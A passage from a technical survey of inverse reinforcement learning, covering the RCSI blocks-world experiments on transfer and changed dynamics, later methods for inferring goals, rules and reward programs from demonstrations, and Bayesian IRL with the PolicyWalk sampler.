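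Disagreements between equally good actions make the bound even looser. A relational classifier that gives the same score to all six opening moves in the three-block world will often pick a different one from the expert, and each such choice counts towards $\epsilon_C$. In the proof, a disagreement contributes the difference between the two actions' scores, which is zero here. The final formula replaces this difference with $\Delta q$, so it counts harmless disagreements as the worst possible mistakes.

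The theorem covers the shaping step if the shifts extend to all states. Adding $t(s)$ to every score in a state changes neither the classifier's choices nor the gaps between scores, so $\epsilon_C$ and $\Delta q$ stay the same. Shaping can tighten the bound only by reducing $\epsilon_R$ or $C$, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a search for low entropy will reduce either. It also doesn't cover Klein's invented transitions, because their rewards don't come from the reversed Bellman equation.

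The bound also applies to the expert's performance under the learned reward, while a user would rather know how well the learner performs under the expert's true reward. A small loss in the first doesn't imply a small loss in the second. For example, if the learned reward is zero everywhere, the expert has no shortfall, but a learner with that reward might do anything. Only the result for perfect learners excludes such cases, and it requires the expert to have a single best action in each state.

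The choice of $\rho_E$ also limits the theorem for tasks that end in a goal. If an expert builds a tower and then waits beside it forever, the share of its time spent building tends to zero. Taken literally, the stationary distribution then contains only finished towers, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the states in which the expert was still building. If the optimal policy for the learned reward ever left the finished-tower states, it would enter states with zero probability under $\rho_E$, which would make $C$ infinite and the bound vacuous.

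Finally, the theorem applies to a single decision process with fixed dynamics and a fixed set of states. Small errors with four blocks do not guarantee small errors with five, because the states are different and the classifier and the tree may generalise differently. Only experiments can show whether a reward learned by RCSI transfers to worlds of other sizes.

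## What the blocks-world experiments showed

Munzer and colleagues tested RCSI on the two blocks-world tasks, stack and unstack, with a simulated expert. They specified the true reward, computed an optimal policy for it and recorded that policy's behavior. Because they knew the true reward, they could use it to measure how well an agent with the learned reward performs, which the error guarantee does not settle.

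### Set-up and measures

Each expert trajectory began in a random state and ended when the expert first chose to wait. After trying various amounts of data, Munzer and colleagues settled on 15 expert trajectories and 300 random transitions. They used 10 trees for the classifier and one for the reward, with a maximum depth of 4. They ran every experiment 100 times and averaged the results. RCSI learned both tasks when it had enough data of both kinds, and the shaping step improved its performance throughout.

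Munzer and colleagues drew each random starting state by first choosing a spatial configuration and then deciding which block went where, rather than sampling uniformly from all states. Five blocks have seven configurations, from a single tower to five separate blocks, so one draw in seven puts every block on the floor. About 43 of the 300 random transitions would then start from the goal state of unstack, while 300 uniform draws from the 501 states would usually include it once or not at all. This helps the learner considerably, but it requires a simulator that can produce any configuration on demand. If the expert's starting states come from the same distribution, a five-block trajectory contains about three choices on average, so the expert makes fewer than 50 choices in 15 trajectories, compared with the 300 random transitions.

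The main measure is the mean value ratio. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\pi^{*}$ the expert's policy and $\hat{\pi}$ the apprentice policy, which is the optimal policy for the learned reward $\hat{R}$. Over 1,000 sampled states $s_i$,

$$\mathrm{MVR}(\hat{R}) = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{Q^{\hat{\pi}}_{R}(s_i,\hat{\pi}(s_i))}{Q^{\pi^{*}}_{R}(s_i,\pi^{*}(s_i))}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the apprentice does as well as the expert. Lower values are harder to interpret because different failures can produce the same score. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent scores about 0.9 if it always reaches the goal one step late, or if it acts perfectly from nine in ten states but never reaches the goal from the rest. With five blocks, an agent that always waits would score about 0.14 rather than 0, because one in seven sampled states is already a goal.

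Two features of the design made the problem easier. The expert never erred, so the experiments don't show how well RCSI works when the expert makes mistakes, as a person would. The designers also supplied the predicates. Two of them, the colours, were irrelevant to both tasks, but clear(X) was close to a solution, since the number of clear blocks equals the number of towers.

### Transfer between numbers of blocks

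Munzer and colleagues trained RCSI on worlds of one size and tested it on others. The stack reward transferred with almost no loss. The unstack reward did clearly worse when all the training data came from worlds with four, five or six blocks.

The learned trees show why. In most cases, the unstack reward was either the general rule that no block may lie on another or a count of clear blocks that works only in worlds of the training size. Both were consistent with the demonstrations, so there was no basis for preferring one.

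Suppose an agent has learned from four blocks that exactly four should be clear. Given a tower of five, it takes down three blocks and then waits, with the last two still stacked. If all five blocks start on the floor, it puts one on top of another. An agent that has learned from six blocks that six should be clear cannot reach its goal in a five-block world. The average over 100 runs therefore probably mixes agents that unstack perfectly with agents that hardly ever finish.

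In the stack task, the reward transfers so well because it counts clear blocks. The unstack data had no flaw that a better algorithm could have detected. An expert might really want four clear surfaces, in which case the rule that looks more general would be wrong.

Munzer and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by mixing demonstrations from four-block and five-block worlds. A state with four clear blocks is a goal only in the four-block world, so the number of clear blocks alone no longer predicts the reward. A tree could still fit the data by counting both the clear blocks and all the blocks, but the relational rule is simpler. The rewards learned from the mixture transferred to six-block worlds. Mixing the worlds worked because the researchers knew which feature to vary. A learner that detected both competing rules could instead query the expert about what to do in a state where the rules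 predict different rewards.

Rewards learned by other methods can also be tied too closely to the training data. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *BC-IRL* that maximum-entropy methods gave high rewards only near the states the expert had visited, which left an agent with little guidance in new situations. Their method adjusts the reward according to how well a policy trained on it matches the expert. Its success rate was more than twice that of the alternatives in difficult generalisation tests on two simulated robot tasks.

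When only the number of blocks changed, learning a reward with RCSI transferred no better than copying the expert with TBRIL, the imitation method that RCSI uses for its classification step. The transfer is therefore due to the relational representation. Q-values are harder to carry over to larger worlds than rewards are, but a copied policy only has to rank the right action first, not reproduce the Q-values. A rule such as "move a clear block that sits on another block to the floor" works for any number of blocks.

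Munzer and colleagues caution that TBRIL and RCSI have different goals and shouldn't be compared directly. They used TBRIL because they knew of no other algorithm that learned rewards in relational domains. They could still have run a conventional inverse reinforcement learning algorithm with hand-made features on five blocks. Without that comparison, they go too far in concluding that such transfer would be impossible in a non-relational representation, "even with special feature design". A penalty for each block that sits on another block would produce the right behaviour in unstack with any number of blocks, though its designer would have to know the task already.

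### A block that cannot move

Munzer and colleagues tested whether a learned reward helps when the dynamics change. Their agent learned by trial and error with Q-learning, which estimates the Q-value of each action and corrects the estimate after every step. The learned tree supplied the rewards, and the classifier's scores served as the initial Q-value estimates. After 50 epochs of 1,000 interactions each, the researchers made one block immovable, and from then on the tower had to stand on that block.

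In the three-block example, if c becomes immovable while a sits on b, the expert's best move, c onto a, is no longer possible. The quickest solution is to put a on c and then b on a, although putting a on c would previously have wasted a step.

After the change, the agent with the learned reward recovered a satisfactory policy, while the copied policy continued to perform poorly. The reward was therefore good enough to learn from in a world the expert had never seen. The result is weaker evidence that learning rewards is the better use of demonstrations, because the copied policy could not learn from interaction and received no new demonstrations. The agent with the learned reward had thousands of further steps in which to adapt, and a single epoch would take nearly three hours on a robot that needs ten seconds per move. Inria's *Scientific report on Protocols of Natural Instruction*, written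 for the European project that funded the work, lists as a drawback that such methods need some knowledge of both the old and the new domain.

Recovery was better when the researchers limited the reward tree to a depth of 2. One of the deeper trees, learned for stack with five blocks, suggests a reason. It correctly gives the highest reward for waiting beside a finished tower, but it also penalizes putting blocks on the floor, especially when the tower is complete. This is a mild version of the imaginary penalty of 100 for taking a block down, and the true reward doesn't include it. The penalty does little harm when one block is immovable, since the agent can always move the other blocks straight onto the tower that contains it. But a deeper tree can keep more remnants of the old policy, and some of them may interfere with recovery.

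*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) reports a compatible result from simulated physical control tasks. After a change in the dynamics, an algorithm whose reward depended only on the state outperformed three other inverse reinforcement learning algorithms. The algorithms differed in more than the form of the reward, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of leaving actions out of the reward.

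### Fifteen blocks

Exact planning is out of reach with fifteen blocks, so Munzer and colleagues replaced the mean value ratio with a cheaper measure, the optimal-actions count. It is the share of 1,000 sampled states in which every action that is best under the learned reward is also optimal for the expert:

$$\mathrm{OAC}(\hat{R}) = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} I\!\left(\arg\max_a Q^{\pi_E}_{\hat{R}}(s_i,a) \subseteq \pi_E(s_i)\right)$$

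Here $\pi_E(s)$ is the set of the expert's optimal actions in state $s$, and $I$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A constant reward scores 0 because it makes every action equally good, including those the expert would avoid. The term $Q^{\pi_E}_{\hat{R}}$ is the value of taking an action and then following the expert's policy. Computing it requires no new plan, so the measure takes little computation, but a high score doesn't show that an agent could reach the goal without the expert.

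| Method and training data | Stack | Unstack |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, 15 blocks | about 0.8 | 1 |
| Learned reward, 15 blocks | at most 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| Learned reward of depth 2, mixture of 4 and 5 blocks | above 0.98 | above 0.98 |

Stack is hard to learn directly in the large world because the quickest way to build the tower is to leave the tallest existing tower standing and move everything else onto it. A classifier therefore has to compare tower heights, which is difficult with short trees. In unstack, the copied policy was perfect, but the reward that RCSI learned from the same classifier did worse. Since the classifier chose the right actions, either the gaps between its scores were unsuitable for computing a reward, or 1,000 random transitions were too few for the later steps in so large a world.

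Rewards learned from the mixture of small worlds did much better. Limiting them to a depth of 2 raised performance on both tasks above 0.98, but the same limit led to poor performance when RCSI learned directly from fifteen blocks, because the limit removed important parts of the reward. The right depth depends on how good the training data are, and a user without access to the true reward would have trouble choosing it.

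Munzer and colleagues then tested the rewards from the small worlds on fifteen blocks, using PROST, a planner that searches ahead from the current state instead of computing a value for every state. A plan counted as successful if it reached the goal within the first 40 steps and stayed there for at least four. For each task they tried ten plans with each of ten learned rewards, and more than 95% succeeded. No fifteen-block state is more than 14 moves from either goal, so a successful plan could still waste about 20 steps. Even so, this is the strongest result in the paper, because the expert's demonstrations never involved more than five blocks.

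### Extensions and replications

No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists RCSI among the methods that aim to generalise beyond the demonstrations, but describes the algorithm without testing it. The claim to be first also needs some qualification, because Li and Meng (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Relational Chains for Robot-Centered Smart Home*, had already learned a reward from an operator's behaviour in a house described by relations. They tested the reward with growing numbers of objects and found that it guided the robot more accurately than a direct record of the operator's actions. Whether their system counts as relational inverse reinforcement learning depends on how much first-order logic the definition requires.

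*Relational Activity Processes for Modeling Concurrent Cooperation* (Toussaint, Munzer and colleagues, 2016), by a team that overlaps with the original one, is the main extension of RCSI. It adapts RCSI to tasks in which several activities run at once. In the paper's simulation, a two-armed robot helps a person assemble a toolbox from five parts, which takes 41 decisions. RCSI was given the complete dynamics.

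| Source of the robot's behaviour | Time to finish | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 21.0 | 100% |
| Random policy | 85.0 | 100% |
| Copied policy, 1 demonstration | 21.3 | 100% |
| Copied policy, 2 demonstrations | 22.3 | 96% |
| Learned reward, 1 demonstration | 22.0 | 80% |
| Learned reward, 2 demonstrations | 21.6 | 100% |

With one demonstration, the agent using the learned reward failed to finish a fifth of its attempts, although random actions always completed the toolbox eventually. An agent with a wrong reward can stay in the wrong state permanently, while a random agent keeps moving. A second demonstration removed these failures but made the copied policy slightly worse, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. In a five-block world with two robot arms, the learned reward again performed about as well as the copied policy. A learned reward should have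 the advantage when the dynamics change after learning, but neither test included such a change. On a real Baxter robot, Toussaint and colleagues ran a planner with a hand-written reward and a policy copied from two demonstrations, but no learned reward.

Later work moved further towards policies. In *Efficient behavior learning in human–robot collaboration* (2017), Munzer, Toussaint and Lopes used TBRIL alone. With six blocks, a policy already trained on five needed fewer instructions and made fewer errors than one trained from scratch. Replacing 20% of the human's instructions with random ones led to three to four times as many mistakes, and replacing 50% reduced performance considerably. RCSI could be more sensitive to such noise, because it depends on the gaps between the classifier's scores as well as on their order. In *Preference Learning on the Execution of Collaborative Human-Robot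 Tasks* (2017), the same researchers gave the robot the task's reward in advance and learned only the user's preferences, as an addition to the Q-function. These preferences carried over when a block was added.

A different group addressed the same problem of size without learning a reward. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) used a program that searches for logical rules consistent with correct and incorrect examples. Their simulated robot learned from towers of two and three blocks and then had to build one of four as well, with new blocks and at new sites. It could do this because it had learned a recursive definition of a tower, as a suitable block at one level followed by a tower that starts at the next. As in the RCSI experiments, the designers supplied the predicates. They also wrote the overall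 objective by hand and told the system which material belonged on the fourth level. The system needed an average of 243 labelled examples before its rules were fully correct and it met every goal, but 77 were enough when Borys and Stepanova chose the examples by hand.

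## Other ways to infer goals and rules about objects

RCSI returns one reward, which depends only on the current state and action. This works for the stack and unstack tasks, but it cannot express an ordering rule, such as folding in a shirt's sleeves before folding the shirt in half, and it doesn't show how certain the learner is. Later methods infer other kinds of objective, including orderings, prohibitions and probabilities over goals. More recent methods also use language models and neural networks to help describe the objects.

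### Objectives that depend on order

*Generalized Inverse Planning* (Xie, Gao and Zhu, 2020) starts from a weakness of rewards that depend only on the current state. In one example, an agent has to reach a goal without first entering a bad state. The goal has a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.8, and the dynamics contain a probability $p$. The penalty for the bad state must exceed 0.16 to produce the right behaviour when $p$ is 0.1, and 0.48 when $p$ is 0.3. A penalty of 0.2 therefore fits every demonstration from the world where $p$ is 0.1 but fails where $p$ is 0.3. A penalty of 0.5 would work in both worlds, but demonstrations from the first give no evidence for choosing it over 0.2.

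Xie and colleagues learn an ordering of states instead. A ranking function $g$ gives each state a number, and a trajectory scores well if $g$ keeps rising along it. The score is the Kendall rank correlation, which for a trajectory of $m$ states is

$$\tau = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{j<k} d(s_j, s_k)$$

where $d$ is 1 if the later state $s_k$ ranks higher than $s_j$, −1 if it ranks lower and 0 if they tie. A trajectory through states ranked 1, 2 and 3 scores 1. If the agent visits them in the order 1, 3, 2, two pairs are in the right order and one is not, so the score is 1/3. What a state adds to the score depends on all the states before it, so the agent needs to remember its history.

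The ranking function adds up the contributions of lifted concepts, such as how many objects have a property or whether all of them do. A grammar builds these concepts from predicates and numerical functions that the designer supplies, and the algorithm tries the simplest first. For each set of concepts, it fits weights by planning with the current weights and adjusting them until the demonstrations rank above the plans. It then keeps the concept that most improves the match with the demonstrations. The algorithm has to plan repeatedly, which RCSI avoids, and it also needs a model of what actions do.

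In the example with the bad state, this method and Maximum Entropy IRL both behaved perfectly at $p = 0.1$, but only this method did so at $p = 0.3$. The two differed little when $p$ was below 0.24, and neither learned anything useful when it was above 0.85.

Another experiment tests order and quantity separately. In an invented ritual, the agent has to take all the torches from one stage, any number of bamboo sticks from the next and four pieces of clay from the last. The demonstrations had five objects of each kind and the test had six. Maximum Entropy IRL, given the same concept language, also learned the right quantities and transferred them. But when the environment no longer forced the agent to visit the stages in sequence, only the new method kept to the order, with a score of 0.96. The transfer to more objects is therefore due to the lifted concepts, while the order is due to the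 ranking. Xie and colleagues also trained their method on 15 human demonstrations of folding clothes in a simulator and applied what it learned to garments with different outlines. They present the outcome as pictures and label the whole paper preliminary.

### Rules about what the expert avoids

Some objectives are prohibitions, such as the rule that a driver must stop at a red light however long the wait, but a weighted sum of rewards can always trade one consideration against another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) infers such rules by combining inverse reinforcement learning with inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit positive and negative examples.

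Experts supply only positive examples, so the algorithm has to create negative ones. It works out how an agent would behave if it knew the goal but none of the rules. Of the actions no expert ever took, it picks the one this agent would be most likely to take. If experts consistently pass up an action that convenient, it is probably forbidden. A rule learner then looks for rules that permit everything the experts did and exclude the forbidden actions found so far. The algorithm bans whatever those rules exclude, recomputes the agent's behaviour and repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds.

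In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, it learned the single rule that no disk may lie on a smaller one. In a traffic simulator, it learned to stop at red lights and to give way to cars from the right. At the junction with traffic lights, an ordinary Q-learning agent had a 32% chance of breaking a rule during training. Banning the inferred actions individually, without generalising them into rules, reduced this only to 25%. With the rules, the agent broke none. It also learned in fewer episodes, although finding the rules took more computing time than they saved.

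The algorithm can learn absurd rules when it has only a few demonstrations. If the light happened to be green whenever an expert arrived, the algorithm might conclude that cars must never stand in front of a red light. The method also assumes that experts never break the rules. If a noisily rational expert jumped one red light, the rule learner would count this as a positive example, and the correct rule would no longer fit.

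Baert and colleagues also specify in advance what form the rules may take. *ILCL* (2025) removes this requirement for constraints written in temporal logic, which can state, for example, that one condition must hold until another becomes true. It searches for formulas with a genetic algorithm that exchanges parts between candidates.

### Probabilities over goals

Bayesian methods give every candidate goal a probability, which indicates how much confidence it deserves, unlike an ordering or a set of rules. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) represents states, actions and goals in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation that describes planning problems with predicates. A goal such as has(gem) acts as a reward of 1 when it is true and 0 otherwise.

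For a noisily rational expert, the probability of goal $g$ after $t$ actions follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \prod_{k=1}^{t} P(a_k \mid s_k, g)$$

For example, stack and unstack might be equally likely at first in the three-block state where a sits on b and c lies on the floor. With $\eta = 1$, the expert moves c onto a with a probability of 50% if the goal is stack and 9% if it is unstack, so this move raises the probability of stack to 85%. If the expert then puts c back on the floor, the probability of stack falls only to 70%, because the model gives such slips a fairly high probability.

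Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found the same weakness in a maze with doors, keys and coloured gems. The agent turned back for a second key, which made sense only if it wanted the blue gem, but Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning still assigned a high probability to the yellow one. Their alternative attributes mistakes to limited planning. The modelled agent searches for a plan, stops after a random amount of effort, carries out the partial plan it has found and then searches again. With this model, an observer can still infer the agent's goal even if the agent wastes its only key on the wrong door.

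The algorithm keeps a collection of hypotheses, each with a goal and a plan. As the agent acts, the algorithm gives more weight to hypotheses that predict the observed states, and it can replace unlikely ones. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it or the state of the world no longer matches it, so it does not have to solve the whole decision process for every goal beforehand.

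The table gives the share of problems in which the true goal ranked first after three quarters of the trajectory, with the average computing time per step in brackets. The last column shows results for a version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that was given the states the agent would visit.

| Domain | Candidate goals | Planning model | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge |
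|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 86% (0.1 s) |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7 s) |
| Block Words | 5 | 91% (4 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2 s) |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6 s) |

The ordinary baseline scored 33% and 5%, no better than guessing, because it had not finished solving the decision process. These results therefore show how much computation it takes to plan for every goal more than they show a defect in the noise model. The planning model also had an advantage because it had generated the suboptimal trajectories itself. But it still did reasonably well on trajectories from five people, with 79% correct in the maze and 73% in Block Words, where the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word.

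The learner can only choose among goals on its list. If the true goal is missing, the probabilities still add up to 1, and a wrong goal may look almost certain. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this limit in a version of Block Words where the possible goals are all the English words the blocks can spell, between 145 and 807 per problem. A model of letter sequences proposes words that would complete the letters already stacked, and the planning model removes those that no longer fit the agent's actions. For example, when i, n and k are stacked, "pink" is a natural guess, but it becomes unlikely once the agent puts t on top of p. This method was about as accurate as checking every word and used a fraction of the computation. It depends on English spelling to suggest candidates, and lifted rules about blocks have no equally convenient source.

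### Rewards written as programs

Language models might be such a source. Eureka, a 2023 system, had a language model write the whole reward from a task description and improve it using feedback on performance, according to *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026). Earlier work on rewards written as programs left more to people. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021), a person writes a program with the numbers left blank and sets conditions, such as that exploring must never earn more reward than unlocking doors.

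Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, replace the task description with demonstrations. A language model receives states from expert and random trajectories and writes an initial set of reward functions in Python. An evolutionary search then improves them. In each generation, the algorithm selects programs with a preference for the better ones, shows the language model their code and some states that they score badly, and asks for a corrected version. The fitness of a reward $r$ is

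$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[\log(1 - D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $D_r(s)$ is the estimated probability that state $s$ comes from the expert, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the recorded action under the learner's policy. Fitness is high when expert states receive high rewards and other states receive low ones. If necessary, the algorithm also trains an agent on the best reward and adds the agent's trajectories to the non-expert examples.

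Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 kinds of task in BabyAI, a grid world with balls, boxes, keys and doors. They compared it with GAIL, which trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Training on a single GRACE reward for many tasks gave a 92% success rate, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for GAIL. GRACE used 8 expert trajectories per task and GAIL used 2,000. When the agent had to find a door from its location, training on GRACE's reward gave a 100% success rate, compared with only 39% for the true reward, presumably because the generated program also rewards progress, while the true reward is given only for success.

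A reward that correctly separates the expert's states from other states may still train agents poorly. GRACE's search reached perfect accuracy on held-out data for all 20 tasks. But agents trained to open the door that matches a key succeeded in 35% of attempts with GRACE's reward and 79% with the true one. In a task with two doors, GRACE's reward often did not account for the order in which the agent should open them. For BabyAI, the algorithm treats only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example, which provides little evidence about order.

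The demonstrations also don't provide all the information. The BabyAI programs take an instruction such as "the red ball" as input, and the demonstrations teach what counts as reaching it. In simulated physical control, where states are lists of numbers, the language model relied on statistics about the expert's states. GRACE came close to the true reward for a four-legged walker, but for a humanoid it fell behind GAIL, which was trained on 200 trajectories.

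A person can read a program to check what the agent will try to do, and can find flaws that nobody could find by reading the weights of a neural network. One of the published BabyAI programs gives a reward of 100 when the target is directly in front of the agent and $1/(1+d)$ otherwise, where $d$ is the distance to the target. Success ends the episode, but an agent that stands beside the ball without facing it receives 0.5 per step. With the discount factor of 0.999 and the limit of 100 steps that Sapora and colleagues used, waiting until the last step yields a discounted return of about 138, compared with 100 for immediate success. The program encodes the correct goal but rewards delay, because its bonus for closeness is not potential shaping.

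Code can also be readable without being informative. In the reward for a simulated hopping robot, the comments describe a bonus when the first two state variables are negative, because they are usually negative in expert states. But the code lowers the reward when either variable is negative or positive, so the best value for both is zero. Even without this mistake, the program would only describe the expert's habits, much like the reward that lists the expert's choices, and wouldn't explain the purpose of hopping.

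### Rewards computed from graphs of objects

GRACE needs states that a program can parse, so it cannot use raw camera images. When the demonstrations are videos, graph neural networks can represent the objects and their relations. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes an earlier method that runs a pretrained object detector and treats each detected object as a node in a graph, with edges for possible interactions. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to multi-stage robot tasks, using videos that don't record the actions.

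In GORDON, each node contains an object's class and the position and size of the box around it, and each edge contains the distance between two objects. A neural network turns the graph into a vector $z$. Training brings together the vectors of frames from the same stage of different demonstrations, even if one demonstrator was slower. The main part of the reward is the negative distance to the average vector of the final frames, $z_g$:

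$$r_t = -\lVert z_t - z_g \rVert$$

The network ignores the robot and gives more weight to objects that have moved, since a swinging arm can dominate the image without advancing the task. Some unfinished states are also close to the goal vector, so a separate classifier adds a bonus when it detects a finished state.

For long tasks, the algorithm cuts the demonstration video wherever the reward changes suddenly, then learns a separate reward and policy for each piece. Like generalized inverse planning, this recovers an order of stages, but the sequence of policies represents the order instead of a history-dependent reward. On four long tasks, the average success rate was 74.4%, which was 35.3 percentage points above the best learned or language-guided alternative and 25.4 points above a reward that the researchers wrote by hand with access to privileged data. These differences measure the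 combined effect of the graph reward and the division into stages, so they don't show how much the graph contributes by itself.

### Does the hard work move into the predicates?

Logical methods may succeed because their designers choose predicates that almost contain the answer. With clear(X), the goal of stack can be expressed just by counting the clear blocks. In the traffic experiments, the vocabulary included a predicate for a car approaching from the right, so the learner only had to connect it with stopping. Baert and colleagues also wrote the background knowledge by hand. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes the meanings of objects and relations as given, and that readers may find this assumption too strong.

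The same blocks-world predicates can express stack, unstack and many other goals, so the learner needs demonstrations to tell which one the expert wants. Even the most useful predicate isn't always necessary. Without clear(X), a learner can still describe stack as having exactly one block on the floor. But some predicates are indispensable. If the state doesn't record colour, a learner can't infer that the expert wants red blocks at the bottom, and may settle on a wrong rule that happens to fit the demonstrations.

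A system can also learn some predicates from data. In *Incorporating Relational Background Knowledge into Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming*, Payani and Fekri (2020) train a network to predict each box's horizontal and vertical position from an image, then define on(X, Y) by hand in terms of those positions. They chose positions because learning on(X, Y) directly from images is difficult even with labelled examples. Their system learns a policy, but a reward learner could use the same predicates, which would reduce but not eliminate the designer's work.

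GRACE goes further in that the language model writes its own helper functions and reuses them. After about ten generations, the model wrote few new functions and mostly combined existing ones. But each cell of a BabyAI grid already contains codes for an object's type and colour, so the program doesn't have to recognise objects itself. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that a goal such as "navigate to the cat" would be hard to write as code, and suggest letting programs call pretrained image recognisers. GORDON doesn't need hand-written logical relations, but it still needs object classes from a detector or simulator, and its designers chose to treat moving objects as relevant and ignore the robot.

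The objection is therefore right that the work moves from writing rewards to defining a vocabulary, but this can still be worthwhile because a designer defines a vocabulary once per domain and writes a reward by hand for every task. Baert and colleagues reused rules from two junctions at a third that combined them, and only had to redefine where the roads and junctions were. For a robot that will only ever perform one task, writing the reward directly may be less work.

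### Readability, transfer and uncertainty

| Method | What the designer supplies | Readability of the result | New numbers of objects | Uncertainty about the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Predicates, functions and a model of the actions | Formulas with numerical weights | Tested from five to six objects of each kind | None, one utility |
| Baert and colleagues | Predicates, background knowledge and the form of the rules | Short logical rules | Rules with variables can apply to any number | None, each action is allowed or banned |
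| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Predicates, a model of the actions and candidate goals | Goals in a planning language | Possible if the candidate goals use variables | Probabilities over the candidates |
| Sapora and colleagues | A state format that code can read, and instructions in some tasks | Code, sometimes only statistics about the expert | Code can loop over all objects | None, one best program |
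| Protopapa and colleagues | Object classes and positions | A neural network | The network accepts any number | None, one reward per task or stage |

A workshop paper on constraints by Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) describes a trade-off between methods whose results people can read and methods that scale to complex problems. The methods in the table show this trade-off, and GRACE falls somewhere in between.

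The evidence for transfer to more objects is weaker than it may appear from the table, because going from five torches to six is a small step compared with RCSI's move from five blocks to fifteen. GORDON's network averages over the objects, so its vector has the same length for any number of them. But the reward measures the distance to finished scenes from the demonstrations, and a finished scene with three extra objects may be far from all of them. A lifted rule avoids this problem because it doesn't refer to a typical scene.

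Only the Bayesian method expresses uncertainty among objectives. Generalized inverse planning uses a probability distribution over plans for a given utility, and GORDON's classifier estimates whether a state is finished without estimating whether it has learned the right goal. GRACE comes closest among the others. It keeps up to 20 programs at a time and selects which to revise with probability proportional to $e^{f(r)}$. These weights resemble a posterior over rewards, but GRACE uses them only to guide the search and returns the single best program. If several programs fit the demonstrations equally well but assign different rewards to a new state, the user does not find out.

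## Asking the expert what to do in a chosen state

A learner that keeps several candidate rewards can ask the expert what to do in a state where those rewards imply different actions. Lopes and colleagues introduced this idea to inverse reinforcement learning. Their learner starts from a few demonstrations and computes a posterior over rewards, which it needs to choose useful states. It then picks a state, receives the expert's action there and repeats the process.

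### From demonstrations to a posterior

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the expert's actions as evidence that shifts probability from some rewards to others. Before the learner sees any demonstrations, it holds a prior $P(R)$ over rewards. If the demonstrations $D$ are the pairs $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)$, their probability under a reward $R$ is the product of the noisily rational expert's probabilities for each choice:

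$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\eta Q^{*}_R(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta Q^{*}_R(s_i,b)}}$$

Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with the prior:

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

The dynamics also influence which states the expert reaches, but their contribution is the same for every candidate reward and cancels.

Ramachandran and Amir write the sum over $b$ in the likelihood as a constant, although it depends on the reward. If a learner left it out, the most probable reward under a uniform prior would always be the largest permitted reward in every state, because that reward maximises every Q-value. Lopes and colleagues write the sum out, so only the differences between the Q-values in a state affect the likelihood.

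The prior encodes what the designer already believes about the reward. A uniform prior over a fixed range assumes very little. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior if most states are expected to have negligible rewards, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the range if a few goal states are expected to stand out. They also prove that if the expert is optimal and the learner knows the expert's whole policy, Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. Its way of choosing among rewards therefore amounts to assuming that most rewards are close to zero.

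Only the prior can favour a reward over its potential-shaped versions, since demonstrations can't tell them apart.

The learner can still act sensibly without settling on one reward. For a fixed policy, the expected discounted reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, and the weights depend only on the policy and the dynamics. The policy's average value over the posterior therefore equals its value under the posterior's mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir conclude that the apprentice policy with the lowest expected regret is the optimal policy for that mean reward.

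### Sampling rewards with PolicyWalk

Calculating $P(D)$ would require adding up the likelihoods of all possible rewards, which is infeasible for all but tiny problems. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, instead draws a sample of rewards in which each reward appears about as often as its posterior probability warrants. It places the rewards on a grid with one axis for each state, and walks from point to point:

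1. Start at a random grid point and compute the optimal policy for that reward.
2. Pick one of the neighbouring points at random.
3. Evaluate the current policy under the new reward. If another action now looks better in some state, update the policy.
4. Divide the posterior probability of the new reward by that of the old one. Move if the ratio is at least 1, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
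5. Return to step 2.

The walk always accepts a more probable reward, and accepts one that is half as probable with probability 1/2. In the long run, it spends time at each point in proportion to that point's posterior probability. $P(D)$ cancels in the ratio, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute it. Keeping the policy saves computation because a small change in the reward usually leaves the optimal policy the same or nearly the same, so a few improvement steps are enough to correct it.

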